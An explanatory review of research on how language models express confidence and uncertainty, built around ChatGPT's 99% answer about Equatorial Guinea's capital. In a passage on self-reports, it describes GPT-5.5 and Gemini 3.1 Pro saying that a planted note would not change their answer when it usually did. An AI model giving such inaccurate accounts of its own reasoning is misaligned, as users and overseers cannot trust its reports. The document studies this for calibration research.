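| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Most general-purpose models described populations more accurately than they reproduced them. One reason is that their samples varied too little. The general-purpose models among the best performers reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in people's responses. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, showed the reverse pattern.

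*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap for opinion surveys. Models came closer to the real survey results when asked once for the distribution of opinions than when made to play many individual respondents. The difference was 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the simulated respondents had the same demographics as the real ones.

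Both studies are about people's choices, which vary, rather than a model's uncertainty over a single fact, such as a country's capital, of which there is usually only one at a time. Still, the results make it plausible that a model could correctly describe a small chance of a change of capital while its samples repeatedly gave the typical answer.

This defence covers only some unfaithful alternatives. When Qwen2.5 72B suggested two dates in 1679 for the founding of Valdivia, it gave the reader no reason to believe either. ChatGPT, by contrast, named a city that the government had been building for years as a future capital, a fact Freiberger could easily check. An alternative outside the answer distribution needs support of this kind because the model's own answers don't support it.

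### How much doubt was justified

A real plan justifies mentioning Ciudad de la Paz, but it doesn't show that 1% was the right probability. A rough estimate needs two numbers: the chance *h* that the move takes place in any given year, and the time *t*, in years, since the model's information ended. If the yearly chance is constant, the probability that the capital has moved without the model's knowledge is

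P(unnoticed move) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

All the rates and gaps in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of a move | Gap of 2 months | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |

ChatGPT's 1% fits a yearly chance of 1% and a gap of a year, or a yearly chance of 5% and a gap of about two months. If the yearly chance was 5% and the gap was a year, ChatGPT should have been about 95% sure of Malabo.

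A yearly chance of around 5% is not unreasonable. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in *n* years as 1/(*n* + 2). In November 2025 the plan was about 17 years old, which gives 1/19, or 5.3%. The rule is crude because it treats every year alike. A move presumably became more likely as more of the city was finished, but the long delay was a reason to expect further delay. Someone who followed the country's politics could have made a better estimate. At around 5% a year, 99% was somewhat too high unless the model's information was very recent.

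Malabo was still the capital when Freiberger asked, so ChatGPT's answer was correct. One correct answer isn't enough to tell whether the true chance was 95% or 99%. Although the decree came within about two months of the exchange, after 17 years without one, it doesn't show that ChatGPT was badly overconfident.

The timing of the decree is slightly more informative. A move in the two months after the exchange had a probability of about 0.9% if the yearly chance was 5%, and 0.2% if it was 1%. The decree was therefore about five times as likely at the higher rate, but unlikely at either. Even if Obiang had signed it a week before Freiberger asked, one wrong answer would not have shown that the 99% was miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about one in every hundred answers to which it assigns 99%.

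A proper test would need many questions about facts that might have changed since the cutoff, such as who holds an office or where a company has its headquarters. A hundred questions would often be enough to distinguish 99% accuracy from 95%. Suppose a model gave 100 such answers with 99% confidence, and its errors were independent. It would make four or more errors about 2% of the time if its true accuracy were 99%, and about 74% of the time if it were 95%.

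### How well repeated answers track the truth

Even a hedge that exactly matches the answer distribution helps the user only if that distribution is a good guide to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why it often is in base models, even though nobody trains those models to report their confidence.

The explanation starts from the penalty that a model receives during training. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer with a probability of 70% on a group of questions, and that answer is right for only 60% of them. If *q* is the probability the model gives to its most common answer, the part of the average penalty that depends on *q* is

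−[0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)].

This penalty is 0.696 when *q* is 0.7 and falls to its minimum of 0.673 when *q* is 0.6, so the model could reduce its penalty by becoming less confident on such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. Perfect calibration here means that the share of the model's most common answer matches how often that answer is right.

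The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. It also requires that this improvement be easy only if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. The argument for this second step is that a model writes one token at a time, so to make all the ways of saying "Paris" a little less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, before it has settled on any wording. The paper proves only weaker versions of both steps.

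They tested the idea on five Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on to each. Given only a school mathematics problem, the add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers, whether or not those answers were correct. The more easily it could do this, the better calibrated the model was.

In more than 650 experiments on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a single sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained assistants were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

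Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. The third was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because training on example answers uses the same kind of penalty as the base model's training, while training on preferences does not. Preference and reward training may therefore harm calibration more than the instruction tuning that usually comes before it, but this evidence comes from one family of models.

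Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on both sets of mathematics problems. Assistants that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder ones. The proposed reason is that a model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. This applies much less to capital cities, which a model can usually recall at once, so reasoning may not worsen calibration in the same way there.

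Williamson's remark that language models are generally well calibrated therefore holds for base models that answer straight away, but chatbot users rarely encounter such models. If ChatGPT resembles the assistants in the study, a faithful report of its answer distribution would probably sound too confident.

The theory also predicts calibration only for questions that resemble the training text, a limit that matters more for Malabo. A decree signed after the cutoff can't affect the penalty during training, so a base model could be perfectly calibrated on everything written up to 2025 and still be wrong about every capital that moved in 2026. This supports the claim that a hedge about recent changes has to be based on something other than how often the model gives each answer.

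### Asking for the probabilities of several answers

Asking a model to list alternatives might make its confidence match the facts better, even if the list doesn't match its answer distribution. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three prompts, which asked for one answer with a confidence, two answers with a probability each, or all possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the third prompt included "None of the above" to cover answers too unlikely to list. A reply might read "Malabo 95%, Ciudad de la Paz 4%, none of the above 1%". The models reasoned before replying, and their most probable answer counted as the final one.

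The table gives the calibration error on two sets of open-ended questions, one of them medical. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, so lower is better.

| Model | One answer | Two answers | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
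| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

A full distribution reduced the error by nearly half or more for every model and had little effect on how many answers were right. Part of the gain could be mechanical, since sharing 100% among several answers leaves less for the first one, and these models were already overconfident. But the full distribution also separated right answers from wrong ones better. For GPT-4.1 on the open-ended questions, the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Lowering every confidence by the same rule would not have changed this figure, so considering the alternatives seems to have helped the model identify its doubtful answers.

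Removing the option "None of the above" also raised the calibration error, from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. Without that option, a model has to divide 100% probability among the answers it can think of, so it gives each of them too much when the right one is missing.

*Hearsay or Fact* (Jhang, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds exceptions to this benefit. In an earlier test of GPT-4, Tian and colleagues found that asking for four answers with probabilities instead of one reduced calibration error on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions, but increased it on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues themselves found that the full distribution worsened Qwen3 4B's calibration on olympiad mathematics. The TriviaQA exception is more relevant here because its short factual questions are the most similar to a question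 about a capital.

These findings are compatible with the SelfReflect study, in which lists mostly failed to match the models' answer distributions. Wang and colleagues scored only the probability of the most likely answer against the facts. They didn't check whether the other answers had the right probabilities, or whether the model would ever have given those answers. Listing Ciudad de la Paz may therefore make the stated probability of Malabo more accurate even if the model would never answer Ciudad de la Paz, much as a person becomes less sure of an answer after being made to think of others.

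### What developers ask for

Companies that build chatbots have published norms for expressing uncertainty that don't require a hedge to match the answer distribution. In the January 2026 edition of its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. Calibration depends on how well Claude's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while transparency about its confidence is closer to faithfulness.

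Whether the two requirements can conflict depends on what "confidence" means. If it means the answer distribution, a model that always answers Malabo would have to say it was 100% sure, even when it had good reason to think the capital might have moved. If it means the model's judgement after weighing its reasons, saying it was 95% sure could satisfy both.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, leans more clearly towards judging a hedge by the facts. The 2025 editions rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. They also advise the model to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. By this standard, the case for mentioning Ciudad de la Paz depends on how likely the capital was to have moved and what Freiberger would have done with the information,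 not on how often ChatGPT would have given that city as its answer.

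## How a model produces a statement of confidence and a list

ChatGPT told Freiberger that its 99% was a qualitative estimate based on "reasoning", not a direct translation of internal probabilities. When she pressed the point, it agreed that this reasoning also rests on statistical patterns from training.

This explanation is weak evidence. ChatGPT generated it in the same way as any other reply, and its training text contains many descriptions of how language models work. It could have written the same explanation even if its stated confidence were an exact copy of a token probability. The reason it gave for the missing 1% is weak evidence too. If the sentence about the planned move came after the number, ChatGPT generated it as a likely continuation of a text that already contained "99%". In that case, the move could have influenced the number only if it was already part of the model's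 computation, for example in hidden reasoning.

Researchers can check a model's account of itself when it describes something they can observe. Zeng and colleagues gave models a school mathematics problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. When asked separately whether the note would change their answer, both models predicted that it wouldn't. They said they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem, which is a sensible way to solve it but usually not what they did.

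Across all the study's tasks, the best model scored only 0.147 on a scale where 0 is no better than a simple rule and 1 is the maximum. Reward-based training improved three smaller models, but apparently not by giving them special access to their own workings. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, though another pair of models did show some advantage in predicting themselves. A model can therefore describe itself correctly from general knowledge about language models, and ChatGPT's description of itself could have the same source. Researchers have to examine and alter the computation itself to find out where a stated confidence comes from.

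### Confidence stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), examines how three open-weight models produce statements of confidence. It appeared in March 2026 and later at the machine learning conference ICML. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and quiz questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, and a request to rate how likely that answer was to be correct. Gemma had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing any reasoning.

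The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to give a rating, by looking back at the question and answer, or automatically as it processes the answer, storing the result for later.

The model's structure makes it possible to tell these apart. Gemma processes text through 62 layers, each of which updates a long list of activations at every token. Through a mechanism called attention, a token's activations can draw on those of earlier tokens but not later ones. In the prompt, a line break separated the answer from the request for a rating. If the activations at that line break already contain a confidence signal, the model must have computed it before it processed the request.

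In a steering test, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 correct answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance". Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence on new questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. Steering at the line break had the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. This order is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and moves to the end of the prompt in later layers.

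In a second test, called patching, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer. This brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token brought back none. The line break therefore carries part of the signal, but other routes may carry some of it too.

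The researchers also moved activations between questions, to rule out the possibility that the restored activations contained only the answer itself, with no separate signal for confidence. When a question with a high confidence rating from Gemma received the line-break activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had much smaller effects.

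The last set of experiments blocked attention between particular tokens to trace the signal's route to the rating. With a short prompt that called for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The signal apparently goes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens between them.

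Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. In Magistral, information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning, so erasing it only at the line break made no difference.

These results support half of ChatGPT's explanation. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, left the rating unchanged. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore not a simple readout of token probabilities. But it doesn't have to come from written reasoning either, since Gemma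 produced its ratings without any.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.71 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

The study also doesn't establish whether the ratings are faithful. The six measures describe the tokens of a single reply, and the researchers didn't sample repeated answers to each question, so some of the additional 38% could reflect Gemma's answer distribution.

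Freiberger's exchange also differed from this set-up because she asked for the answer and the confidence in the same message, so the confidence request was already in ChatGPT's input when it wrote "Malabo". Kumaran and colleagues also asked for both together when they first collected Gemma's answers, and those ratings correlated at 0.63 with Gemma's later ratings of the same answers. The confidence rating for a given question and answer therefore depends noticeably on how the request is arranged.

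### Components that push confidence up

A model's internal evaluation of its answer is of little use if something else determines the confidence it states. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They worked mainly with two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

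For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in place of the model's. They compared the scores the model gave to high ratings, such as 80 and 90, with its scores for low ones, such as 10 and 20. In many cases, inserting the correct answer sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections inside the model caused the difference.

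A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the models' preference for high ratings. Removing 3,000 of the more than half a million connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same across different sets of questions.

The researchers then tested whether these components respond to truth by repeating the analysis with Qwen2.5-3B and four kinds of replacement answer. In their example, the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model has answered "architect".

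| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The preference for high ratings fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. The drops were large partly because the method concentrates on cases where the correct answer lowers confidence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true.

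That is bad for calibration but not necessarily unfaithful, because a faithful confidence should also drop when any other answer, even the correct one, replaces the model's own. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the numbers with repeated answers, so their results don't show whether the numbers were the right size.

Weakening the components made the ratings much better calibrated. On questions from PopQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama-3.2-3B. This shows that the components influence the stated number, but not that the models became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Both models were so overconfident that lowering every rating would have narrowed the gap. A standard statistical correction that only rescales the reported numbers reduced Llama's gap to 0.008.

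### Whether a model acts on its confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, tested whether a model's confidence signal affects its decision to answer a question or only the confidence number it writes. Its lead author, Dharshan Kumaran, also led the study of how Gemma computes its ratings. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, then saw the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

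GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower the first time. In all four models, the probability of the chosen option and the stated confidence both helped to predict abstention, though the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence thus contained information about the models' later behaviour that the option probabilities did not.

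The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction between high and low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence the most and 7.0% of the time when they raised it the most. They had derived this direction from the probabilities of the options, not from stated confidence. The experiment shows that changing an internal confidence signal changes behaviour, but the evidence that stated confidence draws on such a signal is correlational.

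A model can also scale its confidence badly when deciding whether to answer. When told to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, as it should. But on questions where its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

### Whether the three studies agree

All three studies suggest that models have internal confidence signals that researchers can locate and change, but they seem to disagree about where those signals are. In the abstention study, activations just before the answer predicted stated confidence fairly well, whereas in the TriviaQA experiments, activations at the equivalent position had no effect on the rating. The type of question probably explains the difference. A model can evaluate the options in a multiple-choice question before it chooses, but with an open question like Freiberger's,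 it has no answer to evaluate until it produces one.

The disagreement about quality is harder to resolve. Kumaran and colleagues describe an evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues describe components that raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Both could be right if a stored evaluation reaches the end of the prompt and late components then inflate it. Zhao and colleagues regard the components as only part of a larger system, but nobody has shown the two mechanisms working together in one model.

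Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. With ten phrases and TriviaQA questions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.06. With ratings from 0 to 99 and the more obscure PopQA questions, the gap was 0.647. Because a model can be nearly calibrated in one setting and very overconfident in another, neither study establishes how accurate ChatGPT's 99% was. All the models they examined internally are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

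### How a model chooses a second city

These experiments concern confidence in an answer that the model has already given. To list an alternative, a model also has to produce another answer under different conditions. Once it has written "Malabo, though possibly", it selects among continuations of those words rather than among answers to the question.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's answer distribution is 98.9% Malabo, 1.0% Bata and 0.1% Ciudad de la Paz. Bata is ten times as likely as Ciudad de la Paz to be its answer. If the alternative came from the same distribution with Malabo removed, each remaining city's probability would be

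P(city | not Malabo) = P(city) / (1 − P(Malabo)).

For Bata this gives 0.010 / 0.011, or about 91%, and for Ciudad de la Paz about 9%. But the probabilities that the model computes after "Malabo, though possibly" might be completely different:

| City | Probability as an answer | Probability as the alternative, if drawn from the answer distribution | Probability after "Malabo, though possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
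| Bata | 1.0% | 91% | 2% |
| Ciudad de la Paz | 0.1% | 9% | 97% |
| Any other city | 0% | 0% | 1% |

This is consistent, because the words "though possibly" narrow down the kind of text the model is continuing. Someone who qualifies "Malabo" in this way usually has the planned move in mind, whereas someone who wrongly believes the capital is Bata writes "Bata". The model can learn both patterns from its training text, and they affect its probabilities at different points in the reply.

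Suppose also that 30% of the model's replies begin with "Malabo, though possibly". Out of 1,000 replies, about 291 would then mention Ciudad de la Paz as an alternative, and only one would give it as the answer. Bata would appear as an alternative in about 6 replies and as the answer in 10. Someone who used the alternatives to estimate the model's uncertainty would conclude that it was split between Malabo and Ciudad de la Paz, when in fact it rarely gave an answer other than Malabo, and that answer was usually Bata.

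The first city in a list is usually the model's main answer, because the model writes it where an ordinary answer would begin, though asking for a list can shift the probabilities a little. The order of the remaining cities is much less informative about the model's probabilities. In the example, 97% of the lists that begin "Malabo, though possibly" continue with Ciudad de la Paz, and greedy decoding would put it there every time. Getting the same order on a second request shows only that the continuation is stable. The order may also follow a convention, such as naming the present capital before the future one.

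Asking for the capital many times, in a new conversation each time, would reveal the difference, but the probabilities are so low that it could take hundreds of answers to see Bata and thousands to see Ciudad de la Paz.

A model could in principle learn to write a list that matches its answer distribution. Just before it writes "Malabo", it also computes probabilities for the other cities, and later tokens can draw on many of the activations from that point. The experiments on Gemma give little reason to expect this, because altering the activations at that point had no effect on stated confidence, but nobody appears to have run the same test on lists.

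The mechanism that Kumaran and colleagues found might still help a model assign percentages to the answers in a list. If a model evaluates each answer after writing it, it could name Ciudad de la Paz for the wrong reason and then correctly give it a very low probability. This is also untested, but it would be compatible with the SelfReflect results, in which models listed plausible alternatives that didn't appear in their own samples.

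### What post-training adds

A base model learns to hedge where writers hedge, so its hedges won't necessarily reflect its internal signals. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (April 2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues examined eight small models without post-training. They trained the main one, which has 318 million parameters, only on Classical Chinese texts. The others were English and Japanese models of up to 1.56 billion parameters.

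To test for an internal signal, the study measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text. The main model's average perplexity was 31.3 on 92 descriptions of real historical events and 74.7 on 92 descriptions of invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. Perplexity separated real from invented events in six of the eight models. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

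Chen and colleagues asked models questions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects and counted expressions such as "I don't know" and "perhaps". None of the models hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar subjects. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, separated real from invented history well, but it completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

The Classical Chinese model hedged more often on familiar subjects (8.3% of replies) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In its training texts, ministers often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The model seems to have learned the phrase as part of a style. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never hedged.

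Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training to express its uncertainty. Their results fit this view but don't establish it. They didn't post-train any of the models to see what changed, they detected hedges by counting keywords, and their largest model was tiny by current standards. Also, perplexity measures how unexpected a description is, which isn't the same as doubt about an answer. Some of the prompts mentioned oddities, such as a scholar presenting the art of flying, that would be improbable in almost any history book.

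Post-training can create the missing connection, as Lin and colleagues showed when they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, but the connection can be a poor one. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human preferences further inflates stated confidence. They examined only post-trained models, so they couldn't tell whether this training had produced the components they found.

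Preference training can also lead a model to list alternatives that it would never give as its answer. A person comparing two replies about the capital of Equatorial Guinea might well prefer the one that mentions Ciudad de la Paz, because the planned move there is real and relevant. The person can't tell whether the model would give that city as its answer once in ten attempts or never, so the preference makes such replies more common in either case.

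## Ways to make the list match the answer distribution

If a model can't reliably tell in a single pass which other answers it would give, a program can find out by asking it repeatedly. Kirchhof and colleagues tested this method, which they call sample and summarize, in the SelfReflect study. It has three steps:

1. A program puts the question to the model 10 or 20 times at temperature 1, without showing it any of its earlier answers.
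2. The program pastes all the answers into a new prompt.
3. The model summarizes them in one reply, with phrases such as "most likely" for the common answers and "could also be" for the rarer ones.

Suppose ChatGPT would answer Malabo 99% of the time and Ciudad de la Paz 1% of the time (these figures are invented). In about 82% of runs, all 20 samples would be Malabo, and the summary would name only that city. In most of the other runs, one sample would be Ciudad de la Paz, and the summary might mention it as a possibility. Neither result matches the 1% share, because an answer's share of 20 samples can be 0% or 5% but nothing in between.

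The method does filter out cities that the model never gives as an answer. If ChatGPT never answered Ciudad de la Paz, the summary would mention it only if some samples brought up the planned move in passing. The reply would be more faithful, but Freiberger might lose a useful warning.

### Scores and costs

The table shows SelfReflect scores, which measure how much predictions of the model's further answers differ when based on a summary instead of the samples. Lower scores are better.

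| Model | Greedy answer | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 101 | 100 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 96 |

Averaged over the 16 ordinary assistants, the score improved by about 5 points with 10 samples and 6 with 20. Only the smallest model gained nothing from 20 samples. The researchers also wrote their own summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's answers to 334 questions from Natural Questions. Their summaries scored 90 and the model's scored 88, so the model summarized its answers at least as well as they did.

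The method also works when a model summarizes another model's samples. Two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, summarized samples from Qwen2.5 32B. Both scored 90, which is better than the 96 for Qwen2.5 32B's greedy answers. The lists they wrote without samples had scored worse than the greedy answers.

On average, a summary of 20 samples took 4.50 seconds of GPU time and a greedy answer took 1.56. The summary took only about three times as long, presumably because a GPU can generate many short answers at once. None of the samples included reasoning, though, and 20 answers from a chatbot that reasons at length would probably take much more GPU time.

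More samples bring little further improvement in the average score. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B improved from 84 with 10 samples to 82 with 40, and stayed at 82 with 100. Letting a model criticize its first summary after reading 10 more samples didn't consistently help either. The gains are smaller on easy questions. With 20 samples, Qwen2.5 72B improved from 95 to 87 on SimpleQA but only from 87 to 83 on TriviaQA. Gemma 3 27B, whose answers to the TriviaQA questions rarely varied, didn't improve on them at all. On a question as easy as the capital of a country, the summary will usually just repeat the greedy answer.

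A summary can faithfully reflect a model's answers and still be misleading about the facts. One TriviaQA question asks which company announced in 2002 that it would move production from Malmesbury in England to Malaysia. Given 50 of its own answers, Qwen2.5 72B replied that it was most likely Smiths Aerospace but could also be British Aerospace or Dyson, and then named four more possibilities. The correct answer is Dyson. The method does help slightly with accuracy. On Natural Questions, the correct answer appeared in 76.0% of this model's summaries, compared with 71.3% of its greedy answers.

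### Repeating the question by hand

Anyone with access to a chatbot can do a rough version of this by pasting the original message word for word, including any request for a confidence level, into a new chat each time. Web search and memory of earlier chats should preferably be off. Asking for a dozen answers within one chat doesn't work, because each answer then depends on the ones before it. The user then counts the answers, treating different names for the same city as one answer, and compares the shares with the confidence expressed in the responses.

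Asking the question 12 times is enough to show whether a model's answers vary substantially. An alternative with a probability of 25% would be missing from all 12 answers only about 3% of the time. But an alternative with a probability of 1% would be missing 89% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing from its absence. If it appeared once, its share would be about 8%, and the model's 1% would look far too low. Even if all 12 answers were Malabo, its true share could be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming that Ciudad de la Paz is a 1% alternative would take hundreds of chats.

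Asking Freiberger's question again today would test whichever model the chatbot now runs on, and that model's training text may include the January 2026 decree.

### An attempt to train the skill into a model

Writing the same summary without the samples would take less compute. Kirchhof and colleagues tried to train Qwen3 8B to do this, with its reasoning switched off. They collected 10,000 summaries made by sample and summarize, then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to train the model to produce each summary from the question alone. They also tried preference optimization, which makes the better of two replies more likely, with the summaries as the better replies and 10,000 greedy answers as the worse ones.

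The table shows the SelfReflect scores after supervised fine-tuning on questions from Natural Questions.

| Passes through the examples | Training questions | New questions from the same set | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| 10 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| 20 | 87 | 93 | 98 |

The model kept improving on questions it had trained on, but not on others. When the researchers trained it on TriviaQA instead, its score on the training questions improved from 98 to 92 after 20 passes, but its score on new ones worsened from 95 to 98. Preference optimization left most scores the same or slightly worse, even on the training questions.

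Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorized individual summaries instead of learning a general way to describe its answer distribution. A 2-point gain on new Natural Questions questions after five passes is weak evidence to the contrary, but the gain was gone by the tenth pass, and no version did better on new TriviaQA questions. In the Malabo example, this training would probably teach the model to write "most likely Malabo, but it could also be" without making the city that follows reflect its answer distribution any more accurately.

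The choice of worse replies may have contributed to the failure. When a model always gives the same answer, its greedy answer is already the best summary, so training the model to prefer another reply can teach it only style. The study also covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that the skill can't be learned.

### Training a model to hedge one answer

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) have had more success with a narrower goal. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, they trained models to give a single answer with a hedge that reflects how consistently they give that answer. They drew 10 answers from the model for each of 5,654 questions from PopQA. For each answer, they turned the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it into a hedging phrase, and had another model work the phrase into the sentence. They then trained the original model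 on all 10 hedged answers.

Suppose nine of the ten answers to the Malabo question are Malabo and one is Ciudad de la Paz. Each Malabo answer agrees with eight of the other nine, or 89%, which corresponds to "very likely". The Ciudad de la Paz answer agrees with none, which corresponds to "impossible". The model would train on nine copies of "It is very likely that Malabo is the capital" and one of "It is impossible that Ciudad de la Paz is the capital". The second sentence is an odd answer, but including it keeps the cities in their original proportions. The training is meant to change the hedges without changing the answer distribution, and the researchers measured only a small shift in that distribution.

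After training, the faithfulness score (cMFG) of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. These scores are only slightly above the roughly 0.75 that a model would get by saying "50%" every time, but the trained model used the whole scale, calling 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and 2% "certain". Using the same phrases in the same proportions at random would have scored only about 0.63, so its hedges did track its consistency.

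This method is weakest on questions like Freiberger's. Some of its largest errors came on questions where the model was very consistent. Eikema and colleagues also built a version with an add-on that predicts a percentage, which scored 0.78 to 0.81 on the same three sets. However, it put none of its 932 PopQA answers above 80%. Most of those questions were hard for the model, but a system that never goes above 80% might report 75% for Malabo when the model would repeat the answer 99 times in 100.

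A newer method seems to generalize better. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models write a confidence score after every sentence and rewarded scores that were close to the consistency of sampled answers. Smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration discouraged the model from becoming faithful at the expense of the truth. The model also had to predict what share of its own scores would be faithful, meaning within a set tolerance of its measured consistency. The accuracy of that prediction is

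*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, *Z* is 0.84. When a reply is more faithful than the others in its group, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + *Z*. Training therefore most strongly reinforces replies that are both faithful and well judged.

Liu and colleagues trained on only 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They used cMFG*, the variant that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows.

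| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Method of Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rewards with the self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With a prompt designed to make hedges more faithful, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The baseline for cMFG* varies between models, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but on PopQA the trained models' scores followed their consistency at all levels of confidence. In the retest, the earlier method reduced Qwen3 8B's average accuracy from 55% to 38%, a much larger loss than Eikema and colleagues had found with their own models.

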